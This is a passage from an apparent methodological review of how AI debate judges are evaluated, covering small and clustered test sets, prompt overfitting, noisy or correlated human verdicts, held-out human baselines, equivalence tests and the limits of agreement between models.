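Even 22 may overstate how much independent evidence PanelBench contains. Liang and colleagues drew its tournament debates from the quarter-finals and later rounds of a few championships. A team that won its quarter-final and semi-final could appear three times, and rooms at the same stage normally debate the same motion. *DebateBench* has similar overlaps, because Tiwari and colleagues sometimes included two rooms from the same round. If an AI judge has trouble with a particular motion or one team's style, it may make the same mistake in several of these debates.

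Miller shows how large the effect can be. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions wrong. For one model, the ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, while the clustered standard error, which accounts for the shared passages, was 1.34 points, about three times as large. On another reading test, the clustered error was only 10% larger. The documentation for *evalci* (2026), a Python library that does these calculations, attributes the threefold figure to running a model repeatedly on the same item, but in Miller's data it came from different questions about the same passage.

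Clustered standard errors need a reasonable number of clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave unreliable intervals on small sets, as did the Wilson interval, which ignores clusters. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate was reliable at every size.

If all the debates share a motion, no formula can show whether the results would hold for other motions. Liang and colleagues also tried their systems on 25 debates from a Catalan tournament, machine-translated into English, and this time GPT-4 did better than Debatrix. They suggest that a different speaking order at the end may have reduced GPT-4's bias. But all 25 debates had the same motion, so GPT-4 may have been better only at judging that topic. An earlier team used only six debates from this tournament as its test set.

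Debates can also share speakers and raters. Belluzzo and colleagues collected 500 verdicts on 100 debates, but Llama took part in every debate and faced only 20 different people. Any test of an AI judge on this set should report the number of human debaters and motions as well as debates. For the same reason, Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions.

### Choosing the prompt on the test set

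A small test set is also easy to overfit. Suppose a researcher writes ten prompts for an AI judge, tries them all on the same 22 debates and reports the best. If the prompts' verdicts are all independent coin flips, the best prompt will still match about 66% of the results on average. With 320 debates, it would match only about 54%. Real prompts for the same model would produce similar verdicts, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

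A confidence interval around the winning score doesn't correct for this. Messing points out that ordinary intervals also leave out the variation due to the choice of prompt and judge model, which adding more items doesn't reduce. In a test of chatbot safety with three AI judges, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the estimated score, while the wording of the prompt accounted for less than 0.5%. Prompt wording might matter more in debates, where the instructions have to explain what winning means. A small pilot with several prompts and models could show which of them matters.

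Researchers have already reused the 22 tournament debates for a second round of development. In 2025, Nakae and colleagues modified Debatrix to create DbKai, keeping the same GPT-3.5 model. DbKai assesses how well the teams answer one another and whether each is consistent. It uses both assessments to judge the individual points of the debate, then compares the teams on those points instead of adding up scores. It was right in 46 of 66 runs (69.7%).

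With 22 debates, the interval around that result is 49% to 85%, so DbKai probably did better than a random choice. The test does not show this for Debatrix. DbKai still scored slightly below "always Opening Opposition". Its lead over Debatrix is four debates, too few to be significant in a McNemar test with one verdict per debate.

Nakae and colleagues rewrote all the prompts, about 2,300 words in total, and do not describe using a separate set of debates to develop them. If they revised the prompts after seeing results on these 22 debates, the 69.7% is probably too high. Nakae and colleagues attribute the improvement to the way DbKai passes information between its steps, because Debatrix with the new list of qualities but without that change got only 48.5%. That comparison is useful, but it relies on the same few debates. Running the finished program once on new debates would be more convincing.

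There seem to be no published PanelBench results for models from 2025 or 2026. Current models can read a whole tournament debate at once, so they don't need the workaround that gave Debatrix much of its advantage over ChatGPT. It isn't known how they would compare with a judge that always picks Opening Opposition.

### In defence of small sets

Researchers settle for 22 debates because complete transcripts are hard to get. Tournaments usually publish the motion, the teams and the winners, but not what was said. Liang and colleagues had to transcribe video recordings, which many competitions have only for the later rounds, and discard every debate with a missing or damaged speech. Larger collections tend to have simpler material, such as the 631 single speeches that Sternlicht and colleagues used, and a judge that scores speeches well may be poor at following a debate.

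Small test sets are a problem in other fields too. Bowyer and colleagues note that tests of specialised skills increasingly contain only tens or hundreds of items, because expert labels cost so much. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million. They suggest using uncertainty intervals that suit the size of such sets rather than abandoning them.

Wang observes that nobody would complain about a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem, since the chance of doing so by luck is almost zero. But a guess at the winner of a two-sided debate is right half the time, so one correct pick is weak evidence. Each debate would provide more evidence if the AI judge also had to identify the issue that decided the result.

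A few debates can still reveal a serious fault, and 22 rather than 320 are enough to show that GPT-4 had a problem with these transcripts. GPT-4 chose Closing Opposition 56 times over three runs of each debate. However those choices were distributed, it must have chosen that team in at least two of the three runs in at least 17 debates. A judge that chose teams at random would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of favouring Closing Opposition that often.

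Small sets of debates can also refute ambitious claims. If a company says that its judge agrees with panels 95% of the time, and the judge misses five results out of 22, that is strong evidence against the claim, because a 95% judge would miss five or more only about 0.4% of the time. The 17 results it got right would be enough to show that it does better than chance, but they would leave a wide range of possible agreement rates, from 57% to 90%. The cheapest way to narrow that range would be to transcribe the knockout rounds of the next championship, which would also give developers debates that they hadn't used to write their prompts.

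## How does error in the human verdict change the score?

An AI judge that always picks the right winner still loses marks whenever the audience picks the wrong one. Whether an audience can be wrong depends on what the researcher wants its vote to measure. If the aim is only to predict how one audience voted, the vote is correct by definition. Usually the researcher wants to know something broader, such as which side would persuade similar audiences or which team argued better, and a single vote can give the wrong answer.

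### The simplest model

Suppose an AI judge finds the intended winner with probability *a* and the vote finds it with probability *q*. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or, since there are only two sides, when both are wrong:

agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With a vote that is right 80% of the time, the scores are:

| Judge's accuracy | Agreement with the vote |
|---|---|
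| 100% | 80% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% |

Vote error shrinks the 20-point gap between the 90% judge and the 70% judge to 12 points. In general, it multiplies the gap between any two judges by 2q − 1, where q is the probability that the vote is correct. Here q is 0.8, so the multiplier is 0.6. If the vote were a coin flip, every judge would score 50%.

A smaller gap takes more debates to detect. Suppose the two judges read the same debates and make mistakes independently of each other. To have an 80% chance of showing that one judge is better, a researcher needs about 64 debates if the human verdicts are perfect and about 183, nearly three times as many, if they are right 80% of the time. If each judge reads a different set of debates, the imperfect verdicts require about four times as many debates as perfect ones.

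Rearranging the formula seems to offer a way out, because it turns an agreement rate *g* back into an accuracy:

a = (g + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes a related adjustment, using the agreement between machine-made and human labels to estimate how a program would score against the human ones. The labels matched in 97.5% of 3,212 cases, so the adjustment is small. With debates it can be large, and it depends heavily on *q*, the probability that the vote is right. An agreement rate of 74% implies an accuracy of 90% if *q* is 80%, but 80% if *q* is 90%. If *q* is 70%, the formula gives an impossible 110%. The correction also magnifies sampling error. For 74 matches in 100 debates, the Wilson interval for agreement is 65% to 82%. With *q* at 80%, this becomes an accuracy range of 74% to 100%, with the upper end capped at 100%.

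Medical researchers have the same problem when they check a new test against an older, imperfect one. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares correction methods that work only if the older test's accuracy is known and the two tests err independently. Earlier validation studies can sometimes supply that accuracy for a medical test, but nobody has a more reliable test of who won a debate against which to check human votes.

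Agreement among the human judges gives a rough estimate of how often they are right. If two judges each find the intended winner with probability *q*, and err independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². In the National Debate Tournament's knockout rounds, pairs of judges agreed about 64% of the time, which gives *q* = 0.76. The majority of a five-judge panel would then be right about 91% of the time, so a perfect AI judge would score about 91%. This estimate assumes that all debates are equally hard and that judges err independently.

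### When more voters help

If each voter is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of seven 71%. The Marquis de Condorcet published the general theorem in 1785. As long as each voter is right more than half the time, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

A secret ballot doesn't make voters independent in the sense the theorem needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes because they have seen the same evidence, share the same assumptions or sit in the same hot, noisy room. Debate audiences share all of these. If most people in the hall already believe a policy has failed, that belief will push most of them the same way, and a larger audience of similar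 people won't correct for it.

Suppose that in 75% of debates each voter has a 70% chance of being right, while in the other 25% a common prior belief misleads people and the chance is 30%. On average, voters are still right 60% of the time.

| Voters | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, common belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 7 | 71% | 69% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

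With a few voters, the two columns are hard to tell apart. With 101, the majority is almost always right in the first kind of debate and almost always wrong in the second, misleading kind, so its accuracy gets stuck at 75% even if more voters are added.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures this by applying to voters the formula given earlier for repeated runs of the same judge. If the voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, their votes are equivalent to at most 1/φ independent votes, however many people vote. In the example above, φ is 0.125, so the limit is eight independent votes.

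Kohli had nine language models decide whether one sentence followed from another, and treated the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. On one set of 1,000 items, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Ten human labels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. People therefore seem to share fewer errors than these models. However, the comparison can't detect mistakes that most of the 100 people made, because their majority defined the right answer.

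A panel of AI judges is therefore a poor substitute for a bigger audience. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three recent models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Each model chose the better answer 91% to 93% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Together they were worth about 1.4 independent votes. A mixed panel of eleven stronger and weaker models was worth 3.8, yet its majority was right slightly less often (91.5% against 93.3%), so a panel with more effective votes isn't necessarily more accurate.

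High agreement among voters can also mean they are consistently measuring something else. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, because one crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. A correction for random rating error would therefore have treated both panels as sound.

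### How far could chance change a live vote?

We can treat a live audience as a random sample of the people who might have come. The same people vote before and after the debate, so the sampling error depends on how many of them moved. Someone who goes from undecided to one side changes the gap between the two swings by one vote, and someone who crosses from one side to the other changes it by two. If *m* is the share of the audience that moved into or out of "undecided", *c* is the share that crossed sides, *d* is the gap between the swings and *n* is the number of voters, the standard error of the gap is

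√[(m + 4c − d²) / n]

In the earlier illustration of the swing rule, For won by 12 points to 10. If the only people who moved were the 22% who stopped being undecided, the standard error with 400 voters is 2.3 points. If another 12% crossed from Against to For, which the same totals allow, it is 4.2 points. The two-point win is smaller than the standard error in both cases. If two points were the true gap among everyone who might have come, Against would win with another audience of 400 about one time in five in the first case and one time in three in the second.

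In 30% of Zhang and colleagues' Intelligence Squared debates, the gap was under 10 points. They don't report audience sizes, but if 400 people voted in each debate and those gaps were spread evenly between 0 and 10, sampling error would have produced the wrong winner in roughly 3% to 5% of all the debates. A perfect judge would still agree with at least 95% of the results, so sampling error explains little of why the classifiers described earlier reached only 65% to 74%.

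These figures assume that everyone votes both times and that people change their minds independently. In a real hall, one good joke or a badly handled question can sway many voters at once. A correlation of only 0.01 between voters would give 400 voters the same statistical precision as about 80 independent ones and more than double the standard errors.

### When the judge and the audience are misled together

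So far the AI judge's mistakes have had nothing to do with the audience's. If something misleads both, such as a confident speaker with a weak case or a widespread belief about the motion, they agree on the wrong answer and the judge gets credit for it. The formula then needs another term:

agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q) + 2φ√[a(1 − a)q(1 − q)]

Here φ is the correlation between the judge's errors and the vote's.

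Suppose a judge is right in 70 of 100 debates and the human vote is right in 80. If their errors are independent, both are right in 56 debates and both are wrong in six, so they agree in 62. But if the judge is wrong in all 20 debates that the vote gets wrong, plus ten others, they agree in 90. The judge is still only 70% accurate, but it scores higher than a perfect judge, which would agree with the vote in 80. A developer who chose between these two judges by agreement would choose the less accurate one.

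Shared errors cause the same distortion in medicine. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a new test that detects 80% of cases is checked against an older test that detects only half. The new test's measured detection rate is the correct 80% if the two tests' results are independent among infected patients, but 96% if their results have a correlation of 0.4. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) reports simulations with imperfect reference labels in which a classifier no better than a coin toss could get a high score on one popular measure.

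Comparisons between two judges are safer if both share the audience's errors to a similar degree. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference strongly distorted the difference in detection rates between two tests only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other didn't. If one AI judge was trained on past audience votes and the other has never seen any, the first could easily share the audience's errors while the second doesn't.

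Errors in the reference verdicts also distort the score when a language model supplies them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model's answers to mark other models' answers. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the marking model, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer was marked correct whenever the marking model had made the same mistake.

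More elaborate agreement tests have this weakness too. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one randomly chosen human label on each item with a model's label and checks whether agreement within the panel falls by more than a small margin. The models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations under the standard prompt. A model that passes has preserved what the annotators had in common, which would include any mistakes they shared. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels, jointly updates the probability that a label is correct and the probability that the judges share a bias as new judgments come in. A researcher needs some evidence besides agreement to decide between these two explanations.

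### What to do about close debates

The simplest remedy for a noisy vote is to throw out the close debates, as Durmus and Cardie did when they kept only debates with at least five voters and a clear winner. The remaining verdicts are more reliable, but the remaining debates are probably also easier to judge. Suppose 60 of 100 debates are clear and 40 are close. The vote is right in 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the close ones. Judges A and B are both right in 90% of the clear debates, but in the close ones A is right 60% of the time and B 80%. If the judges and the vote err independently within each group, the results are:

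| | True accuracy | Agreement, all debates | Agreement, clear debates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 78% | 72% | 86% |
| Judge B | 86% | 74% | 86% |

When every debate is included, errors in the vote make both judges look worse than they are and hide most of B's advantage. Including only the clear debates makes A look better than it is, and B's advantage disappears. Tournaments most need a good judge for close debates, so a developer who discards those debates never finds out whether the program can judge them well.

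A wide margin also does not protect against shared errors. In the example of the common prior belief, voters split about 70 to 30 in both the misleading and the ordinary debates, so with a large audience, discarding close votes would remove hardly any of the misleading ones.

Weighting each debate by its margin keeps all the debates but gives the doubtful ones less influence. A few landslides can then dominate the score, since a debate won by 40 points counts as much as 20 debates won by two. If margins range evenly from zero to some maximum, 100 weighted debates give about as much precision as 75 unweighted ones. Like discarding close debates, weighting makes the test easier, though less abruptly. A large margin may also partly reflect how many people arrived undecided.

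Another option is to have the judge predict the vote share, or the gap between the two swings, instead of the winner. This uses more of the information in each vote. If the judge predicts that For will win by one point and Against wins by one, it misses by two points, which is a small error for a debate that could have gone either way. But this method tests forecasting rather than adjudication. The judge also needs the opening vote to make a sensible prediction, and a program that is good at picking winners may be unable to produce realistic numbers.

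The choice of error measure can also change which model scores better. An early version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings of toxic comments with the spread of human ratings. It used a measure of distance between distributions that gives different results depending on which distribution comes first. One order favoured Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other favoured Mistral Small. In the simplest version of the test, Claude's decisions about whether a comment was toxic matched people's decisions 61% of the time, while Mistral Small's matched 6% of the time.

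Reporting the agreement rate separately for close and clear debates avoids most of these problems, because it keeps every debate and doesn't change the question. *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) did this for Claude 3 Sonnet on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The model matched the human majority on 82% of all items, 89% of those on which all five annotators agreed, and 61% of the most contested sixth. Dropping that sixth would have raised the overall score to about 86% without any change in the model.

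Splitting the results leaves small groups. About 32 of Zhang and colleagues' debates had a gap under 10 points. If an AI judge matched the human verdict on 19 of them, the interval would run from 42% to 74%, too wide to show whether the judge did better than chance. Researchers also need to set the boundary between "close" and "clear" before they see the results, since otherwise they can move it until the judge looks good. A low score on close debates could be due to errors in either the judge's verdicts or the human vote. Comparing the judge with people on these debates needs extra care, because selecting items on which people disagreed can by itself make a model appear to beat them (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026, *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*).

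Researchers can sometimes improve the verdicts themselves. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in test sets, then had crowdworkers check them. A researcher could similarly recruit more readers for the closest debates. This works well for written debates, but new readers of an Intelligence Squared transcript would miss the speakers' delivery.

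### Debates with more than one acceptable winner

All of this assumes that each debate has one intended winner. In some debates, a careful adjudicator could reasonably vote either way, so a split panel isn't making errors. Suppose six of ten readers vote For and four vote Against. The four think that only Against could have won. Two of the six think that only For could have won, while the other four think either verdict is reasonable and vote For because they have to pick a winner. Eight of the ten would accept Against as the winner and only six would accept For, but an AI judge that answered "Against" would be marked wrong.

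Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, propose asking raters for every answer they consider reasonable. They tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, none of which involved judging a whole debate. The model that best matched people's single forced answers performed up to 31% worse than the model selected using the fuller answers. When several answers seem reasonable, people and models can differ in which one they pick, so a forced choice can make a model seem to disagree with people more than it does.

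Existing audience votes don't include these fuller answers, so researchers would have to collect new ones. When a test accepts either side as the winner of a debate, it also becomes less informative, because every judge gets that debate right. For new panels, though, collecting the extra information takes little work. After each adjudicator has voted, the organisers can ask whether a vote for the other side would have been reasonable.

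## Which people should the AI judge be compared with?

An AI judge that matches a panel's verdict in 70% of debates could be better or worse than a human judge, depending on how often a human would match the same panel. Researchers can measure this by removing one person from the panel and checking how well that person's votes match everyone else's.

### Holding out one person

Suppose five adjudicators have all voted on the same 100 debates. A researcher counts how often one adjudicator's vote matches the majority of the other four, scoring a two–two tie as half a match. Averaging this score over all five adjudicators gives the human baseline. The researcher then scores the AI judge's votes against each of the same groups of four and averages the results. If the AI judge's average is at least as high as the human baseline, the AI judge is as good as a typical member of the panel by this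 measure.

The votes from the National Debate Tournament's knockout rounds are enough to calculate such a baseline. If we treat every panel as having five judges, a judge matches the majority of the other four about 67% of the time. Other comparisons give different figures:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One judge with another judge | 64% |
| One judge with the majority of the other four | 67% |
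| An equally skilled AI judge with the majority of all five | about 71% |
| One judge with the majority of all five, own vote included | 78% |

The 71% relies on the earlier estimate that each judge is right 76% of the time, independently of the others.

All four rows describe the same level of skill. But a researcher who scored the AI judge against the whole panel (71%) and people against one another (64%) would report that the AI judge was seven points better. That lead would come entirely from the majority verdict being steadier than a single person's vote. Sternlicht and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring both models and people against individual raters.

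*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the held-out comparison into a statistical test. The test needs at least three people and 50 to 100 items. For each item, it checks whether the model or the held-out person agrees with more of the remaining people. The model beats that person if its score is significantly higher than the person's score minus a small allowance for the lower cost of using a model. To pass, the model must beat at least half of the people after a correction for multiple tests. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed.

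Calderon and colleagues also report the probability that a model does at least as well as a randomly chosen person. This figure is easy to misread because ties count in the model's favour. Suppose a model and a person give the same verdict in 70% of debates, and each is closer to the panel in half of the rest. The probability is then 85%, even though neither is better.

The test requires the same people to judge every item, but tournament panels change from round to round. Omar and colleagues designed a version for changing panels. It needs at least three human verdicts per item but no record of who gave them, and about 100 items are often enough. They recommend it only when chance-corrected agreement among people is at least 0.2. If each side wins half the debates, the 64% agreement between National Debate Tournament judges corrects to about 0.28, so these panels only just meet that threshold.

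### Why people look worse on close debates

He and colleagues used held-out people to recheck three published tests of AI judges on software tasks. The tests covered 1,163 summaries of computer code, 400 commit messages (notes in which programmers explain a change to the code) and 124 pieces of code rated for readability. Each item had scores from three to nine people. For each test, the team took the best AI judge from the original study and measured its agreement with the median human score. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. The table gives some of the results:

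| What the judges scored | People with one another | Held-out person with the rest | AI judge with the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of Java code summaries | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| How well a commit message describes the change | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| How well it explains the reason | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The AI judges scored below the held-out people on all three tests, although the readability gap was not statistically significant. The AI judge would have seemed better than people in the last two rows if the team had used only the first column of figures. Three newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) did not consistently do better.

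The team then grouped the commit messages by how much people agreed, as Elangovan and colleagues had done. A message was in the high-consensus group if all six people gave it the same score, and in the low-consensus group if their scores were at least two points apart. On low-consensus messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median on the reason for a change was 0.63, while people's agreement with each other was 0.40. Held-out people's agreement with the median was 0.57, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's.

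On code summaries, the AI judge still had a lead when compared with held-out people. When all three raters gave different scores for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median score was 0.41 to 0.45, while held-out people's agreement was close to zero.

Sorting debates by how much the human judges disagreed can create a gap like this on its own. When a panel splits 3–2 and each judge is compared with the other four, a judge in the majority is compared with a 2–2 tie, and a judge in the minority with a 3–1 vote for the other side. If a tie counts as half a match, the panel's judges match the others only 30% of the time, however good they are, while a coin flip would match 50% of the time. In a unanimous debate, they always match, so any AI judge that makes a mistake looks worse than people.

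To measure this effect, He and colleagues put a person in the AI judge's role. They held out one rater and used the other two to decide which summaries were contested. The held-out person appeared to beat the other two by 0.48 on Java summaries and 0.39 on Python ones. GPT-4-turbo had smaller leads on the same summaries, 0.26 and 0.30. A model's lead over people on contested items is therefore weak evidence that it judges those items well.

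A safer design uses one group of people to identify the close debates and another to provide the human baseline. When the team did this for commit messages, GPT-4's lead on low-consensus items shrank to 0.03. This design needs at least six people, so a normal five-judge panel is too small.

In the 2026 paper *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, five people labelled each turn of a conversation. Human agreement was 0.47 on turns where only two of the five chose the winning label and 0.69 where three or four did, largely because the turns were grouped by how many people chose that label. With only two possible labels, an AI judge's agreement with the winning label rose much less, from 0.755 to 0.80.

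### Experts, crowds and audiences

Even a fair human baseline applies only to the panel that supplied it. In Narayanan's study of news summaries, the largest AI judge agreed with the experts but not with the crowdworkers, although both panels were internally consistent. Across the four qualities scored (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), the judge's correlation with the experts ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, compared with 0.03 to 0.07 for the crowdworkers.

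A better model probably wouldn't have agreed with the crowdworkers as closely as with the experts. As model size increased from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded about 0.05. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' scores no better than the largest model did.

The crowdworkers and the experts seem to have responded to different things. Sixteen computer systems had each summarised the same 100 articles. Differences between articles accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowdworkers' scores, but differences between systems accounted for no more than would be expected by chance. In the experts' scores, differences between systems accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation. The crowdworkers' scores were therefore consistent but almost useless for ranking the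 systems.

Although these were summaries, a similar problem could arise with debate audiences. If people vote mainly for the side of the motion they already prefer, their votes may be consistent without showing which team debated better. Researchers could check for this at tournaments where several rooms debate the same motion. If one side wins in nearly every room, the verdicts probably depend more on the motion than on the teams.

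The near-zero correlation between experts and crowdworkers is less likely to carry over to adjudicators and audiences, because a team that performs very badly in the second half of a debate will usually lose with both. To measure how much their verdicts differ, researchers would need both groups to judge the same debates.

The panels also followed different procedures. The experts scored the summaries twice, and saw one another's first scores before the second round. The crowdworkers scored them once, without seeing anyone else's scores, so Narayanan can't tell how much of the difference came from expertise. Debates have the same problem, because adjudicators discuss their decision while most audience members vote alone. The adjudicators' provisional votes would be a fairer comparison for an AI judge that took no part in the discussion.

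Experts from different fields can also disagree. In *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020), science experts, journalism experts and two crowd groups rated the credibility of news articles. Members of each expert group agreed with one another much more than members of either crowd did. But the science experts gave the lowest average ratings and the journalism experts the highest, with both crowds in between. An AI judge's agreement with experts could likewise mean something different when the experts are debate coaches than when they are specialists in the topic.

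An AI judge should be compared with the people whose judgment it is meant to replace or predict. These would be adjudicators working under the same rules if it is judging a tournament, or people with a similar mix of opinions if it is predicting an audience's vote. Omar and colleagues warn that a model can pass their test overall while disagreeing with a smaller group, and suggest testing each group separately. For example, an AI judge that matches the votes of a mostly liberal audience might not match those of its conservative members.

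### Showing that a model is as good as a person

Suppose an AI judge and a held-out adjudicator each try to match the panels' verdicts in the same 22 debates. Only the AI judge is right in three, only the adjudicator is right in five, and they give the same verdict in the other 14. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.73), but the test is too small to show that they are equally accurate. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy (AI judge minus adjudicator) runs from roughly −34 to +16 percentage points, so the AI judge could be much worse.

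An equivalence test requires evidence that the two judges are similar, not just a failure to find a difference. The researcher sets the largest acceptable difference in advance, such as 10 points, and the AI judge passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −10 and +10. If the two judges continued to disagree in eight of every 22 debates, passing would take about 140 debates, even if the observed difference were zero.

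In a bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, Liu (2026) ran such a test on 200 short contributions to UK House of Commons debates about public safety. Liu and a trained collaborator scored how well each speaker justified a position, respected social groups and dealt with counterarguments. Nobody judged who had won. Four language models scored the same contributions, and Liu combined their scores. The models would count as a substitute for a person if their agreement with Liu was within 0.10 of the collaborator's.

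Liu measured agreement with a weighted version of AC1. The last column below gives the result for a program that always chose Liu's most common score. This column is not in the thesis and was calculated from the published score totals.

| | Collaborator | Models | Difference (95% interval) | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.04 (−0.070 to −0.005) | 0.87 |
| Respect | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.05 (−0.080 to −0.025) | 0.94 |
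| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 (−0.064 to 0.058) | 0.29 |

The models passed on all three qualities. On justification and respect, they agreed with Liu significantly less than the collaborator did, but the difference was small enough for them to count as equivalent to the collaborator.

The constant scores make this much less impressive. On justification and respect, giving every contribution the same score would have matched Liu's scores more closely than the models did. This can happen with AC1 because most contributions received the same score. On weighted kappa, which Liu had planned to use as the main measure, the two people's agreement was only 0.12, 0.25 and 0.05.

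On counterarguments, the models did beat the constant score, but the human baseline was poor. Liu gave the top score to 48% of contributions and the collaborator to 1%. They interpreted the instructions so differently that matching their level of agreement doesn't show that a model can score counterarguments well.

Liu's test would also fail a model that agreed with people much more than people agreed with one another, because it might be giving safe, repetitive scores. Omar and colleagues would pass such a model, because it may have found the panel's shared opinion more reliably than a typical member does. Their rule makes more sense for replacing an adjudicator, and Liu's for simulating individual audience members, where the spread of opinion matters.

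*Judge's Verdict* takes another approach and asks whether a model falls within the normal range of human agreement. Three people scored 1,994 answers to questions, which gives three pairs of people and three kappas. The *Judge's Verdict* team calculated a z-score for each model:

z = (κ_model − μ_human) / σ_human

Here κ_model is the model's average kappa with the three people, and μ_human and σ_human are the average and standard deviation of the three human kappas. A model is "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 27 models in the top tier, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

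A model can pass this rule more easily when the human kappas vary more. If the human kappas are 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a model at 0.78 fails with a z-score of −2.4. If they are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, the average is the same, but a model at 0.70 passes with a z-score of −0.8. Scoring more answers wouldn't solve this, because σ measures differences between people rather than uncertainty about the result.

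The published z-scores are also hard to reconcile with the formula. Llama 3.1 70B has a z-score of 0.61 even though its kappa of 0.798 is below the human average of 0.801. Bagel-34B is classed as super-consistent with a kappa of 0.804, while GPT-4.5, which has a higher kappa of 0.806, is classed as only human-like. The researchers explain that the human average varies with the model in the group, but their formula uses only the kappas between people, which don't depend on the model. An interval for the difference between the model's kappa and the human average, with an acceptable margin set in advance, would be easier to interpret.

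### Why agreement between models is no substitute

Human baselines are expensive, so researchers may be tempted to show that several models agree with one another instead. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of agreement on 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.4 analysed each case, and three senior law students and three other models scored how thorough each step of its analysis was compared with the court's reasoning.

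The models agreed with one another at 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.09 for the students. Each model's scores correlated at only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the models were reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation.

The students were less erratic than 0.09 suggests. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most were near the top of the scale, which left little variation for them to agree on. The small variation also made their average hard for anyone to predict. If we treat 0.09 as the typical correlation between two students, we would expect a fourth student's scores to have a correlation of only about 0.14 with the average of the other three. All three models did slightly better than that, so the study doesn't show that they did worse than a fourth student would have.

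The models' higher agreement doesn't show that they were better than the students either. The models may have agreed more because they recognised differences in quality that the students scored inconsistently, or because they had the same habits. More human scores, unlike more agreement between models, could help separate these explanations.

The Touché 2025 evaluation provides clearer evidence. In it, programs debated a simulated user for five turns on each of 100 topics. Human annotators marked whether each reply gave the right amount of information ("quantity"), was true and well supported ("quality"), was relevant, and was clear. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (Miyaguchi and Johnston, 2026) analysed how six language models had judged the same replies. For the first three standards, the correlations between the models' judgments ranged from about 0.65 to 0.91.

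Against the human labels, the six models had F1 scores of 0.51 to 0.64, below the organisers' baseline of 0.67. F1 combines precision (the share of a judge's "yes" answers that were correct) with recall (the share of true "yes" cases it found). The baseline had a recall of 1.00 on all four standards, as a program that always answered "yes" would.

The models did worst on quality. If the baseline always answered "yes", its precision of 0.24 means that about 24% of replies met the standard, so picking replies at random would have been right about 24% of the time. When the six models said that a reply met the standard, they were right only 15% to 18% of the time.

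In one debate, the user argued that the Earth is round, and the program was supposed to disagree but argued the same thing. The annotators marked the reply as failing all four standards, while all six models marked it as meeting all four. Checking whether the six models agreed would not have revealed this mistake, though the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones might catch it.

Using models from different companies doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges from different companies agreed with one another more than with human labels. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better when they treated the AI judges as independent, but not when they accounted for shared errors.

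DeepDebater's similar win rates from three different models are therefore not three independent confirmations that it outdebated the human-written cases.

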